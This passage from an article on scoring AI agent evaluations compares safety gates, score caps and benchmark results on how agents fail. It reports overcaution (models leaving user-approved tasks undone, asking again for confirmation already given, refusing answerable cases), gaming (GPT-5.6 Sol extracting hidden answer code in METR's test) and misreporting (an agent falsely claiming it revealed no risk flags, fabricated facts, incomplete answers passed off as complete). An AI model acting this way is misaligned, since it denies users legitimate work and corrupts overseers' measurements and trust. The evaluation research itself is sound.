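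The same reasoning applies to the camera shop, where the agent should normally hand over anything it is less than 89% sure of. If the cost of a hand-over rises from $1 to $10, that threshold falls to 73%, and S's gain over the 100 refunds falls from $282 to $120. If the overloaded clerk also makes an extra $50 mistake in one of every ten hand-overs, the threshold falls to about 64% and the gain to $30. S still beats N, which loses $50, but a benchmark that counted every hand-over as $1 would greatly overstate its lead.

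No fixed weight can capture this, because the cost of the next hand-over depends on how many are already waiting. Lonkar therefore adds a limit on the share of cases sent to review, or on the hours reviewers spend on them. Lonkar would not let a system work unsupervised if no confidence threshold keeps both its reviews within that limit and its serious errors within bounds. A firm whose clerk can take only ten hand-overs per 100 refunds would have to hire more help before using S, or get S to handle at least eight more of every 100 refunds itself.

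## Should a serious failure cancel a correct result?

A firm that assigns a dollar cost to every failure accepts that enough correct refunds can make up for any of them. If a leak of bank details costs $100,000 and a correct refund is worth $5, then 20,000 correct refunds offset one leak. The customer whose details leaked might reasonably object, since other people's refunds do nothing for them. Some evaluators therefore don't let accuracy offset certain failures. Such a failure may cancel the credit for a single run or disqualify the agent.

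### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score but leave it out of their overall reliability score, which is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

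Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that most of the risk comes from rare events. An agent that behaves safely in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were one of four equal dimensions, the catastrophes would lower the agent's overall score by only 0.0025. They therefore treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

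The safety score is still an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99, so the two agents would both pass or both fail a limit on this score alone. A firm would need to check the frequency and severity of violations separately, and the paper defines a measure for each.

The reliability score also excludes accuracy. The paper's twelve metrics are meant to be independent of it, so an agent that is usually wrong can still be reliable. The scheme provides one figure for accuracy, one for reliability and a constraint on safety, but no rule for weighing them against each other.

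### Four rules for one refund

Evaluators who want a single number can choose a rule that limits how far a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another. Suppose a refund task has five correctness criteria, such as refunding the right amount, and five safety criteria, such as not sending bank details to anyone else. The two components are the share of correctness criteria the agent meets and the share of safety criteria it meets. The weighted average below gives them equal weight. The geometric mean is the square root of their product. The minimum is the lower of the two, and the gate gives 1 if the agent meets all ten criteria and 0 otherwise.

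| What the agent does | Correctness | Safety | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Forgets to say when the money will arrive | 4/5 | 5/5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sends the customer's bank details to a stranger | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pays correctly but breaks every safety rule | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
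| Gets most things wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The weighted average ranks the run that breaks every safety rule above the one that gets most things wrong. The geometric mean and the minimum reverse that order, and the gate gives both runs a score of zero.

The forgotten date and the leaked bank details get the same score under every rule in the table, because each run misses one criterion out of ten. A designer who thinks the leak is worse has to give that criterion more weight or apply the gate only to criteria of that kind.

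Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compare the first three rules in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, using a score with four equally weighted components. If three components are at 0.9 and the fourth is at zero, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, whereas the other two rules give zero. They choose the geometric mean because it falls smoothly and because a hard minimum lets one badly calibrated component decide the score. The paper proposes a method but reports no test results. The geometric mean also stays fairly high until a component gets close to zero. If the fourth component is at 0.1, the score is 0.52.

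Shukla and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that every component is necessary evidence. Whether that holds for failure behaviour depends on the measure. Agent N's graceful share of failures is zero, so any geometric mean or minimum that includes this share is also zero, despite N's 90 correct refunds. If the silent-failure-free rate is used, N scores 0.90 on both rules, while S scores 0.89 on the geometric mean and 0.80 on the minimum. Both rules have one clear advantage over the average, which is that an agent that hands over every refund scores zero instead of 0.50.

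### Every criterion or nothing

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest of the four rules, giving the agent credit only if it meets every criterion. Its 100 tasks are everyday work for a personal assistant, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. They are based on clusters of more than ten million real requests. Each task comes with realistic files (a median of 188), some of them out of date or contradictory. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against 340 correctness criteria and 381 safety criteria, and code tests grade the other ten.

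The study tested 12 models in five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions, though one model was missing from one harness. It used three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each, for a total of 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, 62.5%, and GPT-6 Luna the lowest, 18.8%.

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Met every criterion | 23,552 | 44.4% |
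| Correct, but failed a safety criterion | 2,589 | 4.9% |
| Failed on both correctness and safety | 5,751 | 10.8% |
| Failed on correctness only | 21,197 | 39.9% |
| Unresolved | 11 | 0.02% |

Of all runs, 15.7% failed a safety criterion. A safety gate cancels those that also had a correct result, which make up about 5% of all runs, or 9.9% of the runs that met every correctness criterion.

Cancelling correct results that came with a serious failure may change which model ranks first. The last column below is calculated from the other two and shows roughly how often each model met every correctness criterion.

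| Model | Pass rate | Correct runs that failed on safety | Pass rate without the safety criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 6.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 6.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 7.1% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 13.8% | 68.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 7.1% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 14.2% | 54.8% |

Gemini 4 Carbon would rank first on correctness alone but ranks fourth with the gate. Its correctness lead is just over a point and might disappear on a different set of 100 tasks. The difference in safety is better established. Gemini failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of all runs and Astra in 9.4%, and the 95% interval for the gap is 6.4 to 16.1 points.

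"Safety" is a broad term in these rubrics. In a freight task, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost somebody money. The most-failed safety criterion among the 20 tasks chosen for public release requires a plan for collecting a child from school. 79.5% of submissions failed it, and an answer can fail just by not mentioning the school run. Koc and colleagues judge that omitting the required point would fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group, so these criteria partly measure completeness. They also acknowledge that the study has no principled measure of harm.

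Like plain accuracy, the gate gives no credit for graceful failure, so it would rank N ahead of S unless enough of N's correct refunds involved a safety breach.

### High averages and few clean runs

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea had agents do routine office and customer-service tasks that involved sensitive data, with no attacker present. Each institute built its own test environment and ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three anonymous models. The table gives the results from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

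| Tester and model | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria met | Runs fully correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Model A | 85% | 84% | 39% |
| Singapore, Model B | 68% | 70% | 14% |
| Singapore, Model C | 34% | 64% | 2% |
| Korea, Model A | 73% | 79% | 8% |
| Korea, Model B | 59% | 60% | 3% |
| Korea, Model C | 7% | 60% | 0% |

In the best-known result (top row), an agent met about 85% of the criteria but completed only about 40% of its runs without a fault. That result is for one model in one institute's environment. In Korea, the same model completed 8% of its runs without a fault, and the institutes attribute the difference to their set-ups.

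Much of the drop from 85% to 39% arises because a run must meet every criterion to pass. A typical run had about nine or ten criteria. If Model A had an independent 85% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all in about 21% of runs. It did better than that in Singapore because its failures were concentrated in fewer runs. The same calculation with Korea's lower rates gives about 8%, which matches the result there. A low joint pass rate therefore doesn't show that correctness and safety conflict. The joint rate also falls as a designer adds criteria, so pass rates from benchmarks with different numbers of criteria aren't comparable.

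*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round of testing with three models and 12 scenarios. The agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, environment and group of scenarios, but only 15% to 58% of runs were fully correct and safe.

An average can hide a serious failure, as one scenario shows. A pushy customer whose laptop is late asks who the supplier is and what it charges, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, two models met every correctness criterion every time, but neither had a fully safe run. They met 43% and 47% of the safety criteria, so equal weighting would give them about 0.72 and 0.73, scores that look tolerable even though both models broke a data rule in every conversation. The third model met 97% of the correctness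 criteria and all the safety criteria. An equal-weight average would also have put it first, so here the gate lowers the other two models' scores but doesn't change which model wins.

Handing a case over to a person doesn't guarantee safety. In one refund run in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the agent rightly decided that a supervisor should review the request. It then told the customer that the company had rated them a "critical" risk and put them on a watch list. Afterwards, it reported that it hadn't revealed any risk flags. A scheme that gives half marks for every escalation would give this run half marks too.

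Evaluators must also decide how to score safety when an agent achieves too little to do any harm. Baek and colleagues mark a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never took the step it concerns. An agent that sends no email, for example, gets no credit for keeping health information out of one. In the first round, 82% of Model C's safety criteria in Korea were not applicable, so its safety score of 60% is based on only 47 judgments. *ShellBench* instead fails a run on safety if it leaves no files. When Koc and colleagues excluded those runs, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of safety failures fell from 20.6% to 15.8%.

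### A cap on the score

A designer can also let a serious failure limit the score without reducing it to zero. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes this approach in AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check the log of a run against them. Several evaluators each give a score from 0 to 100, with a weight of 3 for critical evaluators, 2 for important ones and 1 for low-priority ones. The final score is the weighted average or the lowest critical score, whichever is smaller.

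Suppose two critical evaluators, each with a weight of 3, give 100 and 40, and two important evaluators, each with a weight of 2, both give 100. The weighted average is (300 + 120 + 200 + 200) ÷ 10 = 82, but the critical evaluator's 40 caps the final score at 40, however well the rest of the run goes. A low score from an important evaluator lowers the average but doesn't cap the final score.

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 conversations from tau2-bench. In one, a customer suspects that she has booked some flights by mistake, and the agent cancels the two duplicate reservations. Tau2-bench gives the agent full marks, but AgentPex gives it 85. The agent had made four minor stylistic slips, such as remarking that the customer's itinerary now made more sense, which lowered its score for following the output rules to 85. AgentPex always treats that score as critical, so the overall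 score could not exceed it.

This example also shows a weakness in the tiers, which depend on the type of rule rather than the harm from breaking it. The paper lists checking a customer's identity before changing an account as a workflow rule, and the workflow evaluator is only "important". Skipping the check might therefore set no cap, while an unwanted remark does. The evaluator that checks the final result avoids this problem because its priority is normally low but becomes critical if the agent gets the outcome wrong, for instance by making a booking it should have refused.

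A full gate would have been much harsher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect reward in 58 conversations, but 48 of them contained at least one violation of procedure, so only ten would have kept their credit. The most common violation by far across all of that model's conversations was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and few firms would cancel a correct refund for that.

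Sharma and colleagues warn that their tool can also penalise one mistake twice, because it may extract the same instruction as both a workflow rule and an output rule. A small mistake in the order of steps would then lower the average and could set the cap too.

### When the agent cheats

The choice of rule matters most when an agent gets its result by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

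| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first figure and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. The second interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

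The reason for cancelling a result is different when the model cheated than when it leaked data. An agent that leaks a customer's card number while booking a flight has still booked the flight, but a model that looked up the expected answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. It might have succeeded without cheating, though, so counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate what it can do. A buyer who needs work done within the rules can accept that underestimate, but it might falsely reassure someone assessing whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

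### What a gate throws away

The first objection to accuracy was that it gives very different outcomes the same zero, and a strict gate does this too. In one *ShellBench* task, the agent has to find a restaurant that suits four people and name the files behind its decision. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't name the required files, and they got the same zero as a recommendation for a restaurant that was closed that evening.

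This is mainly an argument against gating everything. The guardrail rule in AutomationBench-AA shows that a designer can gate the serious failures and still record progress. Publishing the components alongside the pass rate also recovers most of the information the gate hides. Koc and colleagues did this when they rescored their runs without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information. The best score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, but only two neighbouring pairs of the 12 models swapped places. Among the five harnesses, whose averages had been close, one moved from fourth place to first.

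Gates also push weak agents' scores close to zero, which hides differences between them. In Korea's first round, Model B met 59% of the correctness criteria and Model C only 7%, but just 3% of Model B's runs and 0% of Model C's were fully correct and safe. At that level, a developer could improve an agent a great deal without changing its pass rate. Among stronger agents, a gate can widen the differences. In one part of the second round, a model that met 91% of the correctness criteria and all the safety criteria had 58% clean runs, while one that met 80% of each had 17%. A buyer may not care how two unusable agents rank, so a gate is more suitable for making the final choice than for tracking early progress.

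Grading errors are a more serious problem, because a single mistake can erase a good run's score. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, independently of one another. With ten equally weighted criteria, a weighted average would lower a perfect run's score from 1 to 0.98 on average. Under a gate that gives zero for any failed criterion, the same run would have an 18% chance of scoring zero. *ShellBench* reports evidence of such errors, with six of 40 unchanged submissions receiving both a pass and a fail when graded repeatedly.

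An evaluator can reduce the damage from wrongly reported breaches by rechecking the verdicts that cancel a run's credit. Only 2,589 *ShellBench* runs lost their credit on safety criteria alone, so people could review those without rereading the other 95%. Code can also check some rules more reliably than a language model, such as whether a payment went to the right account. Reviewing only the failed runs would never catch the opposite error, in which the grader overlooks a serious breach and the run keeps full marks, and code would catch only some of these cases.

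### Cancelling a run or rejecting the agent

A gate that cancels only the result of the run where a failure occurred is lenient towards very serious failures, because each one lowers the score by at most one correct result. Suppose one agent gets 95 of 100 refunds right but leaks a customer's bank details during one of those 95. The gate cancels that refund, so the agent scores 94. It still ranks above a second agent that gets 93 right and leaks nothing.

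Anyone who believes that no amount of accuracy can make up for such a leak needs a gate on the whole agent. Lonkar proposes one for systems that read financial documents. A system must keep its error rate in critical fields, such as amounts and account identifiers, below a preset limit, however good its average is. The test uses the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate rather than the observed rate, so a lucky result on a small sample isn't enough to pass.

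For the refunds, a firm might accept at most five silent mistakes per 100. N made ten, so it fails. S made two, but with only 100 refunds the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 6.2%, so it hasn't passed yet either. It would pass with no more than two silent mistakes in 124 refunds. The firm could then choose among the passing agents by accuracy or cost. Under this rule, handing over cases helps S only by reducing its silent mistakes, so S gains nothing by handing over more once it is safely below the limit.

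An agent just above the limit fails and one just below it passes, however similar they are. The limit also brings back the trade-off that the gate was supposed to avoid. A firm can't demand a leak rate of zero, because no finite test can establish one, and its own clerks presumably make mistakes too. If it accepts one leak in 10,000 refunds when it could have insisted on one in 100,000, it has decided that a cheaper or more capable agent is worth the extra leaks.

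## Do accurate agents also fail well?

If the most accurate agents also behaved best when they failed, a firm could buy the most accurate one without deciding how much failure behaviour should count. It is harder than it looks to find out whether real agents resemble N and S, because people use the word "trade-off" for two different things. A single agent can avoid mistakes by handing over more refunds, including some it would have got right. Two agents can also differ in how well they choose which refunds to hand over, so one may do better on both accuracy and failure behaviour.

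### One agent at different levels of caution

Suppose N states how confident it is before it acts on each of the 100 refunds. The firm can then tell it to act only above a certain confidence and hand over the rest. With invented confidence figures, N's results might change like this:

| N acts on | Correct | Silent failures | Handed over | Error rate among the refunds it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
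| All 100 refunds | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| The 90 it is most confident about | 85 | 5 | 10 | 5.6% |
| The top 80 | 77 | 3 | 20 | 3.8% |
| The top 60 | 59 | 1 | 40 | 1.7% |

N's coverage is the share of refunds it acts on, and its selective risk is the error rate among those refunds. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. The standard metric that Traub and colleagues criticised is the area under this curve.

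When agent N moves along the curve from 100 refunds to 90, it makes five fewer correct refunds and five fewer silent mistakes, so its equal-weight score in the rate version stays at 0.90. With 80% of the weight on failure behaviour, the same step raises its score from 0.90 to 0.93.

S has a better curve, at least at this level of caution. It acts on 82 refunds and gets 2 wrong, while N acts on 80 and gets 3 wrong. S also completes 80 correctly, compared with N's 77, so it scores higher whatever the weights are.

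How quickly the error rate falls depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. If N's confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, handing over ten refunds would avoid one mistake on average, and N would have got the other nine right. With perfect discrimination, handing over ten would remove all ten mistakes. Calibration is a different property. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every refund and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the firm decide which refunds a clerk should see.

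The curve comes from research on classifiers that make one decision at a time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that it doesn't transfer directly to agents, because an agent deciding whether to stop halfway through a task also has to consider actions it can't reverse and uncertainty left over from earlier steps.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on browsing the web and reading files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The researchers ran each task five times and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

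Accuracy climbed steadily over those two years, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration and rule compliance improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most models already scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, though some lost accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

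Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes scores for 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability therefore rises more slowly than accuracy, though the two are clearly related. The correlations below are calculated from these scores.

| Measure | Lowest and highest score | Correlation with accuracy |
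|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 to 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.92 suggests that accurate agents also fail well, but part of it comes from how the measures are calculated. An agent that claims to be certain of everything and gets 80% of its tasks right has a calibration error of 20 points, so it scores 0.80 for calibration, the same as its accuracy. It can raise that score by solving more tasks without getting any better at recognising its mistakes. The same is true of the Brier score, which makes up a third of the reliability score and is calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome.

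The most accurate agent on the tracker fits this description closely. It has an accuracy of 80.0%, a calibration score of 0.80, a Brier score of 0.81 and a discrimination score of 0.54, which ties for the lowest of the 15 agents. Discrimination here is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent gave the success the higher confidence. Guessing would score about 0.5, so this agent's confidence is almost no help in telling which tasks it got wrong. N's invented figures would give a discrimination score of about 0.85 if ties counted as half. That is higher than any agent's score on the tracker, so real risk-coverage curves are probably flatter than the one in the table above.

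The relationship also seems to change at high accuracy. Among the nine least accurate agents, discrimination rises with accuracy (a correlation of about 0.75), but among the six most accurate, the correlation is about −0.6. Six agents are too few to establish a real decline, but a buyer would be choosing among these six.

Discrimination is only a precondition for failing well. The researchers asked agents for their confidence after each run, so an agent could report low confidence and still have told the customer during the run that everything was settled.

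The newest models on Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

### Models that know more and admit less

AA-Omniscience covers newer models, but only on factual questions without tools. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis with hallucination rates for the spring models from a bb.lv news report, *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026). Figures marked "about" or "under" are calculated from the others. The autumn questions were harder, so the spring and autumn scores aren't comparable.

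| Season and model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026: GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 |
| Spring 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 33 |
| Spring 2026: Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | 26 |
| Autumn 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Autumn 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Autumn 2026: Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 4% | 46 at most |

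In both seasons, the more accurate a model in this table is, the higher its hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to most of those, or about 37% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered fewer questions correctly but gave wrong answers to only about 20% of all questions.

However, the table exaggerates the conflict, because most of its models were included because they lead one of the rankings. Models that lead on different measures will often look like opposites even if the measures are unrelated or mildly correlated across all models. The table does show that a buyer choosing among the best models can face the same choice as the firm with N and S.

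Overall ability and good failure behaviour can also go together. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon also came first on the Intelligence Index with 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. (The headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate.) Overall ability and failure behaviour aren't measured independently here, since the non-hallucination rate makes up 5% of the index. It adds about 4.5 points to Carbon's score and about 1.6 to Fable's.

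By contrast, Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the Intelligence Index of the time, nine points behind the leaders, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. But it gave a wrong answer to only 22% of the questions it failed to get right, a record low.

Two versions of the same model provide a cleaner comparison. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 56% and an Omniscience Index score of 16. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has an accuracy of 55% and a score of 33. Wrong answers must therefore have fallen from about 40% of all questions to 22%. Google evidently changed how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, without noticeably changing how much it knows.

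HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, offers some evidence that better models also fail better. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives average hallucination rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In the Claude family, the rate falls from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. But these rates appear to cover all questions, so a model that can answer more of them correctly will have a lower rate even if it is just as likely to make up an answer when it can't.

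### When a second-best verdict earns 0.8

Agents with tools are harder to compare, because researchers disagree about how much credit to give a cautious answer. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gives it partial credit. The paper's benchmark, MIRAGE, has 750 cases from an online shop, Wikipedia and Reddit, many of which look different once the agent finds hidden evidence. For example, a customer might look like a fraudster until the agent opens the order history. The researchers ran eight models on 115 of the cases.

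An agent earns 1 for the best verdict, 0.8 for an accepted alternative and 0 for anything else. The paper calls the average "decision accuracy", although it is higher than accuracy in the usual sense whenever an agent picks an accepted alternative. For three of the shop's verdicts, the scores are:

| Best verdict | Agent approves | Agent denies | Agent escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 | 0 | 0 |
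| Deny | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Escalate | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Sakib and colleagues describe the accepted alternatives as conservative and harmless, which is true of escalating a fraudulent request. But an agent that escalates a legitimate request scores 0, the same as if it had refused the request, while an agent that refuses a request it should have escalated scores 0.8.

This gives an unsure agent little reason to ask for help. Suppose it can't tell whether a customer is honest, so the best verdict is either "approve" or "deny". If "approve" is best, denying and escalating both score 0. If "deny" is best, denying scores 1 and escalating scores 0.8. Escalating is better than denying only if "escalate" is more likely than "deny" to be the best verdict. In the rate version, escalating earns the same credit whichever verdict is right.

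Some of the alternatives that earn partial credit on Reddit aren't cautious. When the best verdict is to ban a user, an agent also gets 0.8 for a permanent ban, or for banning the user and deleting their posts. The paper treats these as equivalent actions, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of 50 such partial scores. Their agreement suggests that the alternatives have similar effects, but not that an agent choosing one has recognised its own uncertainty.

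Sakib and colleagues also rescored the runs, giving credit only for the best verdict. This barely changed the order of the models on Reddit, where the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, but changed it much more in the shop (0.58) and on Wikipedia (0.33). The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and cases | Best verdict | Accepted alternative | Neither | Normal score | Strict score |
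|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B, 35 Wikipedia cases | 12 | 12 | 11 | 61.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.1, 50 shop cases | 5 | 14 | 31 | 32.4% | 10.0% |
| Mistral Small 4, 50 shop cases | 13 | 5 | 32 | 34.0% | 26.0% |

Accepted alternatives added 27.4 points to Qwen's score on Wikipedia. In the shop, GPT-5.1 and Mistral Small 4 have nearly the same normal score, but Mistral found the best verdict more than twice as often. Sakib and colleagues say that the models with the largest gains tend to escalate, flag or ask for more evidence instead of committing themselves, and that a human operator would often prefer this. That may be true of GPT-5.1's 14 alternatives, but the 31 cases where it got no credit could also include cautious verdicts on customers it should have approved, so the score doesn't measure how cautious it was overall.

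The researchers also measured honesty more directly by checking whether the reasons an agent gave contained facts that appeared neither in the answer key nor on any page it had visited. In the shop cases, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same decision accuracy (54.8% and 54.0%), but Flash gave fabricated facts in 24.0% of its runs and Pro in 10.7%. Across all eight models, the correlation between decision accuracy and fabrication in the shop cases was only about −0.2.

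### Answers that leave out what the agent couldn't see

An agent can also mislead people without making anything up. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests what happens when a company's access rules hide some relevant documents. In one task, the visible files on a company takeover suggest going ahead with caution, but a restricted file reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. The agent can't open that file, but a visible one mentions that restricted material exists.

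The benchmark has 72 tasks, and in 58 of them important evidence stays hidden. Tallam compared three simple programs, each of which follows a fixed strategy:

| Strategy | Share of incomplete tasks presented as complete | Answer score across the three task groups |
|---|---|---|
| Silent filtering: answer from the visible files and mention no gap | 100% | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Answer from the visible files, but warn that evidence is missing | 0% | 0.58 to 0.67 |
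| Fail and report: stop where policy requires it, and say what is missing | 0% | 1.00 |

The benchmark counts stopping as the correct answer wherever policy requires it, so the last row doesn't show that reporting gaps makes an agent more accurate. The program in that row also reports every gap perfectly, which no real agent could be sure of doing. These figures therefore only confirm that the scoring separates the strategies. The first two rows are more useful here because both programs earn exactly the same answer scores, even though one always misleads the reader and the other never does.

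Tallam also ran five real models on two of the three task groups, using different software for different providers, and warns against treating the results as a leaderboard. On the takeover tasks, Claude Opus had the best answer score, 0.68, and never presented an incomplete answer as complete. Claude Haiku scored 0.49 and presented incomplete answers as complete in 6 of 21 cases, while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.42 but never did this. On a later set of security incidents, Haiku never did it either, but refused to answer in 21% of the cases where it could safely have given a partial answer. The strongest model therefore did best on both measures, but a weaker model could overstate its answers on one kind of task and be too cautious on another.

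### Proceeding too readily and stopping too often

To detect both kinds of error, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 144 scenarios about staff records and computer infrastructure. In 120 of them, the agent lacks something it needs before it acts, such as an employee's ID or permission to delete a database. The other 24 supply what was missing, so the agent should go ahead. They tested seven models from four developers, though they call these seven model families.

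Each model ran under three conditions: with no policy on when to stop, with a policy in its instructions, and with a separate program that inspected every tool call before it took effect. The program checked that no required field was empty and that the agent's assumptions about the system were true. It also used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the user had approved the action. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of hazardous actions blocked and the second is the percentage of authorised tasks completed.

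| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 / 70.8 | 77.5 / 79.2 | 90.0 / 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 / 25.0 | 75.8 / 4.2 | 90.8 / 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 | 81.7 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 91.7 |
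| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 / 54.2 | 77.5 / 66.7 | 88.3 / 83.3 |

With the extra program, the models blocked about 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and completed 75% to 92% of authorised tasks. These are the study's best-known figures, and they come from the last column. Without the program, the models blocked 51% to 80% of hazardous actions and completed 25% to 92% of authorised tasks.

Without a policy, the models made opposite kinds of error. Llama completed nearly every authorised task but also went ahead with almost half of the hazardous ones. The two Claude models stopped more of the hazardous ones but left at least 70% of the tasks the user had explicitly approved undone. Across the seven models, the two error rates have a correlation of about −0.6.

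That looks like the trade-off along a risk-coverage curve, but the Claude models also distinguished poorly between hazardous and authorised actions. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 61.7% of hazardous actions and failed to complete 70.8% of authorised ones, so it was no more likely to stop when something was missing than when nothing was. GPT-5.4-mini did better on both measures. Llama, probably the least capable of the seven, had the largest gap between its rate of stopping hazardous actions and its rate of failing on authorised ones. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the percentage by about four points, and small differences between models mean little. But Opus completed 7 and Llama completed 22, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

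Telling the models to be careful had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without the instruction but only one with it, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The same instruction improved the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini on both measures.

With the separate program, all seven models blocked nearly the same share of hazardous actions. The test favours the program somewhat, because the scenarios contain exactly the three kinds of gap it checks for. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that failure behaviour depends on the model alone. A firm that adds such a program to Llama gets an agent that blocks more hazardous actions than any of the seven models does without it.

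### Different meanings of failing well

These studies can't be combined into one correlation, because each counts something different as failing well.

| Study | What counts as failing well | Counted over |
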